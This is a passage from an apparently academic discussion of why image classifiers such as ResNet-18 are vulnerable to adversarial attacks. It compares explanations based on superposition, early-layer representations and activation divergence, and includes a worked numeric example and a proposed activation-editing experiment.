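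The comparison between robust and non-robust models has the same weakness as the comparisons of divergence. Training changed both interference and robustness, so one need not have caused the other. Superposition also seems less inevitable in some vulnerable networks than in others. An ImageNet ResNet-18 computes 1,000 class scores from 512 features, so the directions for the classes must overlap. A CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 computes only ten scores from the same number of features, yet standard attacks also fool it. Superposition could still explain the CIFAR-10 network's vulnerability if its earlier layers contain enough overlapping features.

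Lee and Vijayan suggest that the vulnerability begins in the early layers, which give different images very similar representations. The codes for different classes were close together in the first block and further apart in the fourth. A shift of 0.1 covers half the distance between two classes that are 0.2 apart, but only a twentieth of the distance if they are 2 apart.

Their own measurements don't support this very well. The reference points on their grids adapt to the spread of the data, so a shift that was large compared with the distances between images should have been visible in the first block. But the attack hardly moved images there.

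### Divergence as the route

All of these explanations are compatible with the view that divergence causes vulnerability. Non-robust features, interference and crowded early codes are properties of the trained network, and they do harm only when an attack changes the activations. On this view, they lead to an error through divergence, so preventing the divergence would prevent the error whatever its original cause.

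This reply works if a defence removes the divergence completely. If it removes only part, the result depends on which part. Consider a ten-class network with 512 features in its last hidden layer. The differences between the ten weight rows span at most nine dimensions, so at least 503 dimensions have no effect on which class wins. Suppose that an attack moves the representation by 10, and that the component within those nine dimensions has length 1.5 and is enough to cause an error:

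| Part of the shift removed | Remaining divergence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Error |
| Everything outside the nine dimensions | 1.5 | Error |
| Everything inside the nine dimensions | 9.9 | Correct |

In the last hidden layer, a particular component of the shift causes the error, since removing about 1% of the divergence prevents the error while removing 85% does not. The total size of the shift is only a rough indicator of that component. Madaan and colleagues' penalty halved the total divergence on CIFAR-10 but added less than two points of robust accuracy, as one might expect if much of the divergence it removed was harmless.

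The earlier layers are harder to analyse because the layers after them are not linear. A direction that is harmless for one image may be harmful for another, or become harmful once the shift is large enough. Researchers could test whether direction matters at a middle layer by editing the activations of attacked images there. One edit would remove only the component of the shift along the gradient of the margin, and the other would remove an equally long component in a random direction. If the first edit corrected many more errors than the second, direction would matter there too. If both corrected about as many, the total size of the divergence would be a better explanation in the middle of the network than it is at the end.
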